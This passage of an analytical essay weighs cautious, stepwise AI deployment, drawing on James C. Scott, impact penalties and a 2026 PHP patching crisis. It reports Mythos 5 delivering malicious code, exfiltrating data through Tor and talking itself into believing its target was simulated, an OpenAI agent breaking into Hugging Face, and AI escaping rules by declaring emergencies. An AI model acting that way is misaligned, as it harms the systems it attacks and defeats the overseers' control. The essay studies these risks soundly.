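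The main advantage of staged release is that someone other than the AI can observe the results. But rare failures may not appear in a small release. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks. A trial of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 tasks. If users then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would fail about 100 times on the first day. Even a large trial doesn't help if nobody recognizes the failure, or if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a trial.

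Tests before release missed the problem with Mythos 5. Anthropic had rated the model's behavior as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in UK AISI's scenarios it tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often. (Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its true rate may be higher.)

The first step can also be more dangerous than it looks. Mythos 5 attacked the software project during a test, which developers usually consider the safe stage before release. In the same month, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. Developers therefore need to take small steps in testing too, by restricting what a model can reach even if they trust it.

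UK AISI at least had someone watching who could stop the test. Its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found the malicious code only during that review, and UK AISI then stopped all related tests. OpenAI acted only after the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted it to announce that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). This slowdown is close to what Scott meant by standing back to observe.

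### Why current models pose little risk

If small steps by developers were making AI safe, outside reviewers should be able to identify the safeguards responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for them in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

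This makes the good record so far weak evidence for staged release. A developer whose models can't do catastrophic harm will avoid a catastrophe whether or not it releases them carefully. The difference will matter only once they can, which may be soon. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company kept to the same release schedule, each new model would be about twice as large a step as before, without anyone having decided to take larger steps.

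Outside observers are also slow, and they see only what the company shows them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months after July 15.

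METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic sensibly wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that admitting outside evaluators is voluntary.

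A developer also has to be willing to stop when the evidence calls for it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. A company in a race has a strong incentive to call its next planned step small, whatever its actual size.

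Rules for developers can thus lose their purpose much as a formula for an AI can. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in protest, argues that reformers need to look beyond specific rules and laws to the culture of the companies. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that culture is essential, since determined people can game any rule, but wants rules and laws as well. Unlike an impact penalty, staged release keeps human judgment in the process, but it works only if the people who notice a problem can delay the next release. Robinson concluded that he could do more from outside OpenAI.

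## When does caution do more harm than good?

Delaying the release of an AI model also delays its benefits, and Scott's rules have the same drawback. He knew they could not hold everywhere. In a footnote, he says planners could waive the preference for reversibility if, for example, catastrophe seems imminent and they have to decide quickly. Firefighters cut down trees to make a firebreak, even though new trees will take decades to grow.

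Scott also conceded that the social orders the planners set out to replace were typically so unjust that almost any new one might seem better. Small, reversible steps tend to protect whatever already exists, including oppression. Someone abolishing slavery, for instance, should want the change to be hard to undo, because no later discovery could show that slavery was right. Executions are different because a court may later discover that it convicted the wrong person. Scott considers this irreversibility the strongest argument against capital punishment for people with no other objection to it.

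### What Scott's critics say he left out

In a 1999 review of Scott's book for the *London Review of Books*, the economist Paul Seabright tells of a couple who bought a vineyard in the south of France in the early 1970s without knowing how to make wine. They followed the advice of two professors, a wine expert and a geologist. A leading French guide compared their first vintage to one of the great wines of Bordeaux. Seabright says nobody who hears the start of this story expects it to end well, because people prefer stories in which book learning fails, and he thinks Scott has the same bias.

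Seabright's more serious complaint is that Scott uses "failure" in two senses. A scheme may deliver less than its keenest supporters hoped, as nearly every scheme does, or it may leave people worse off than if nobody had tried it. Soviet collectivization left people worse off and scientific agriculture did not, but Seabright argues that Scott laments the two as though they were alike. Even in the forestry case, Scott never says whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. Seabright adds that modern hygiene and public health reduced infant mortality by replacing folk practices such as cutting umbilical cords with dirty sickles.

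In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander notes that James C. Scott himself admits many of the gains from planning. Unplanned old cities had no sewers, and their residents died of cholera. The Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops in the twentieth century, saved millions of lives. Alexander wonders how much of Scott's case still holds after these admissions. He also challenges the advice to go slowly by citing Japan's Meiji Restoration, in which a new government changed much of society at once and succeeded.

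Scott's choice of cases limits what he can establish. If 90 out of 100 failed schemes were large, we would learn little about the danger of large schemes unless we also knew how many large schemes succeeded.

In Scott's defense, he argues that disaster requires an authoritarian state and a powerless population as well as an overconfident plan, so the success of scientific farming in democracies doesn't refute him. Alexander suggests that Western farmers did well because they could adopt one advance at a time and see how it worked, whereas Tanzania's farmers had the whole package imposed on them. The vineyard was a small step too, since one couple risked their own money on one estate. Scott notes that even in Meiji Japan, technical teams began by studying farmers' own innovations, which they then took to the laboratory to perfect. So while these successes are good evidence for listening to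 experts, they are weak evidence against proceeding step by step.

People may die while planners wait for the results of each step. Suppose a new wheat would prevent 10,000 deaths a year but has a 10% chance of a crop failure that would kill 50,000 people. If another year of trials would halve that chance, the trials would save 2,500 lives on average, but 10,000 people would die because of the delay. If the crop failure would kill 500,000 people, the same trials would save 25,000 lives on average and be well worth the delay.

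### Can ingenuity rescue a badly planned project?

The economist Albert Hirschman, whom Scott quotes with approval, thought that people who foresaw every difficulty would never start many worthwhile projects. According to his principle of the *Hiding Hand*, planners underestimate the obstacles, so they begin projects that would otherwise have frightened them off. They also underestimate how creatively people will overcome those obstacles when they appear. If this is generally true, careful forecasting can do harm by discouraging people from starting worthwhile projects.

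Hirschman had studied only eleven projects. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) argues that Hirschman's benevolent hand has an "evil twin", which leads overoptimistic planners into projects that ingenuity does not rescue. *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (Flyvbjerg, 2016), a companion test with more and better data, rejected Hirschman's principle at p < 0.0001, meaning that if the principle were true, data this unfavorable to it would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. ENR's *Study* describes a later analysis of 2,062 public projects, such as dams, railways and power plants, built between 1927 and 2013 in 104 countries. On average, extra benefits did not make up for cost overruns, and projects with large overruns tended to have disappointing benefits as well.

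This is strong evidence against counting on creativity to save a project, but weaker evidence about which projects people should have started. A dam forecast to cost 100 and yield 200 might actually cost 140 and yield 160, which is much worse than promised but still a gain. We also can't use completed projects to measure the value of those that cautious planners never began. The evidence doesn't contradict Scott's own rule, because he advised planners to leave room for later improvements and never suggested that they could safely underestimate the difficulties.

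### When doing nothing is dangerous

An impact penalty compares an AI's actions with a baseline, and for some jobs the usual baseline of doing nothing is a disaster.

Suppose a self-driving car is heading for a fallen tree and will crash unless the AI steers around it. If the penalty covers every difference from what would have happened had the AI done nothing, then an intact car with unhurt passengers is a large departure from the baseline. Say the departure is 50 units, λ is 1, and completing the trip earns 40 points. Steering around the tree scores 40 − 50 = −10 and crashing scores 0, so the AI drives into the tree.

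A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the AI from saving the car. But attainable utility preservation (AUP) also penalizes gains in the AI's ability to achieve goals, because otherwise the AI would have a reason to disable its off switch. The AUP formula treats a crash much like a shutdown, since the AI can't pursue any goal after either one. The penalty that discourages the AI from resisting shutdown therefore also discourages it from preventing the crash.

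Lindner and colleagues consider the stepwise baseline especially unsuitable for driving, because it represents what would happen if the AI let go of the wheel at that moment. The ordinary inaction baseline is also unsafe if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. The simulations that designers use to catch delayed effects have a related flaw, because they assume the AI will do nothing after its present action. A robot would incur a penalty for jumping, because the simulation leaves out its plan for landing and predicts that it will fall over. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the AI would actually do next.

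Experts could also write a safer baseline, such as slowing down and pulling over, but this takes time and isn't possible for every task. Lindner and colleagues say researchers must solve the problem before using impact penalties on tasks that need continuous control.

### Protecting bad conditions along with good ones

Impact penalties are based on the assumption that people have already arranged the world roughly as they want it. This is reasonable in a living room, where the vase is on the table because someone put it there, but less so for a polluted river or a village whose landlord has seized the common land. If an AI helped the villagers recover their land, a penalty based only on the size of the change would be large, even though the change was for the better.

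Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that discovers how to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing another job. It should capture the carbon, but the penalty discourages it. Suppose each ton captured counts as one unit of departure, and the reward for the job doesn't mention the climate. Then for any λ above zero, however small, the AI scores best by leaving the carbon in the air, because capturing it adds a penalty and no reward.

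An impact penalty can separate harm from benefit only if it includes some account of what people value. Designers could supply one through AUP's auxiliary goals, for instance by including clean air among them and penalizing only losses. But to do this thoroughly, they would have to judge how good every possible situation is, and they turned to an impact penalty because they couldn't write such a complete objective. The penalty saves them this work only where little change is a reasonable proxy for little harm.

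Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback. The AI that could capture carbon would then ask, and would probably receive permission. This seems a better use of an impact measure, because the measure only has to find the changes that deserve someone's attention, without distinguishing good ones from bad. However, asking takes time, which the car approaching the tree doesn't have.

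### Too cautious to be useful

An AI can be so cautious that it does no work, like the AUP agents that never reached their goal when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designers think their objective might be. So the less designers trust their objective, the less their AI will do. Inaction is harmless in a gridworld, but people would die if an AI responsible for dispatching ambulances did nothing.

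Some researchers doubt that impact penalties would help with the largest problems even if they worked perfectly. When Turner asked such skeptics to explain their pessimism, he listed several reasons he shared or found reasonable, including that nobody had explained how low-impact AI would lead to a stable and good future.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had raised a similar concern. He hopes that AI will help people negotiate agreements, improve institutions and build safer AI, all of which would have a large impact. He thinks the most likely disaster is a gradual one, in which AI makes the world change faster and faster until people hardly understand what is happening and can no longer steer it. He doesn't see how this would involve more impact than the things people want AI to do. In his view, low impact is the right aim if people have the technology to transform the world,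 have agreed not to do so, and mainly fear doing it by accident. He considers that situation unlikely but worth planning for.

This objection is convincing against treating impact penalties as a complete answer to AI risk, but it is much weaker against using one on an AI office assistant, whose job doesn't require large effects on the world.

Turner's list also included competition. An impact penalty takes time to build and computing power to run, and training takes longer if developers begin with a very cautious AI and relax the penalty slowly. A developer that uses a penalty may therefore fall behind one that doesn't. If the AI is powerful enough, everyone else's caution is wasted if even one developer sets the penalty too low or drops it. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of dropping the penalty in any given year. The chance that at least one drops it is 40%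 in the first year and 92% within five years.

How much caution hurts a developer competitively depends on whom it protects. Companies will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their databases, so that kind of caution can be a selling point. Caution that protects outsiders is harder to sell, just as factories have little reason to control pollution that drifts elsewhere. But any developer can point to less careful rivals to justify going faster, and if they all do, nobody gains a lead. Competition is therefore a better reason for rules that bind every developer than for less caution.

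### The PHP patch and the NSA outage

In late 2026, organizations around the world had to weigh the danger of an unpatched flaw against the danger of a rushed patch. The flaw was in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the maintainers had known of the flaw for two years. The team of one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors had not thought it urgent, and had debated how to fix it without breaking other people's PHP extensions. Their concern for compatibility was the sort of caution that Scott recommends, but it left the flaw in place.

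AI then made the delay more dangerous. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, a researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol identified a critical flaw, and the security company Wiz independently found two. Attackers could use them to run their own code on a web server without logging in. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz's researchers say the flaws had existed for decades, but working out how to exploit them was nearly beyond human ability until AI made it much easier.

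OpenAI, the maintainers, security companies and governments spent two months preparing a response in private. The delay was useful because it gave them time to write and test protections. But on October 20, a day before the planned announcement, someone revealed on an internet forum that the flaws existed. TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* relays a report that government, health and education websites across Europe shut down temporarily to avoid attack. Patients who needed information from a health website that day may have suffered, even though the site could easily come back online.

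The PHP team released its fixes on October 21. The head of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the announcement to hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then to millions, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told organizations to patch immediately or take their systems offline. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* reports that CISA had not yet seen any attacks itself.

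On November 17 the NSA's own internal network went down, which kept much of the agency's staff at home for three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the PHP patching and said some systems had not come back up as expected, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. CNN's *NSA outage hits key facility for Middle East intel operations* (2026) adds that officials in Georgia had to rely on backups and other channels to reach colleagues in the Middle East, where the United States was at war with Iran.

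Haste may not have caused the outage. It came nearly four weeks after the fixes, and the NSA attributed it to scheduled routine maintenance. A former official told CNN that the network had also failed during earlier upgrades. "It wasn't designed, it evolved," the official said. That complicates Scott's preference for institutions that people keep reshaping over plans imposed from above, because a system that has evolved for decades may be too poorly understood to change safely. But the lack of a single design also limited the damage, since many of the NSA's other networks were too old and isolated to be affected.

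Whether to patch before testing depends on the system. Suppose that three days of testing would cut the chance of an outage from 5% to 1%, and that an outage costs 100. Testing is then worth 4. If an unpatched public website has a 1% chance per day of a break-in that costs 1,000, waiting three days costs about 30, so its owner should patch immediately. If the daily chance on an internal network is only 0.01%, waiting costs about 0.3, and the owner should test first. CISA's advice to start with systems connected to the internet follows the same logic. (Internal networks still need the patch, because an intruder who gets in elsewhere could use the flaws to go deeper.)

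### Who may declare an emergency?

In a footnote, Scott allows an exception to his rules when catastrophe "seems imminent", but he doesn't specify who decides whether it does. This gap is serious because he observes elsewhere that people challenged high-modernist planners least during wars, revolutions and economic collapse. If planners can declare the emergency themselves, they can set the rules aside just when they face the least resistance.

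In the PHP case, authority was divided:

| Who | What they could do | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The PHP team | Release the fixes ahead of schedule | Public details of the flaws or evidence of attacks |
| CISA | Set a patching deadline for civilian federal agencies | Evidence of attacks |
| Website owners | Take their own sites offline | Their own judgment |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that the PHP team had announced its reasons before the release. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*, CISA gave the civilian agencies three days to patch, from October 26 to 29. On October 23, the security firm CrowdStrike had reported seeing only probing and failed attacks. The deadline may still have been necessary, since quick patching may have prevented successful attacks. The order didn't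 cover the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department. Each party could act only within its own area, so a false alarm by one would have done limited harm.

An AI that could declare its own emergencies would be much harder to restrain. If emergencies exempted it from a rule against irreversible actions, it would have a reason to find emergencies. Similarly, Mythos 5 found many bad reasons to believe its target was simulated when that belief would have excused an attack.

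Even an unbiased AI would raise mostly false alarms if real emergencies were rare. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is a real emergency, and the AI recognizes 99% of real emergencies but also mistakes 1% of ordinary situations for emergencies. In 10,000 situations, it would declare about 100 false emergencies and one real one. If it suspended the rules each time, it would be wrong to do so in about 99% of cases.

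It would be safer for the AI to alert a person, who would then decide whether to suspend the rules. When there is no time for that, people can approve particular responses in advance. A car could have permission to brake or steer around a tree, and a security agent could have permission to disconnect a server under attack but not to erase it. However, such permissions cover only emergencies that someone foresaw. In any other emergency, an AI that can't reach a person in time may have to let a disaster happen that it could have prevented.
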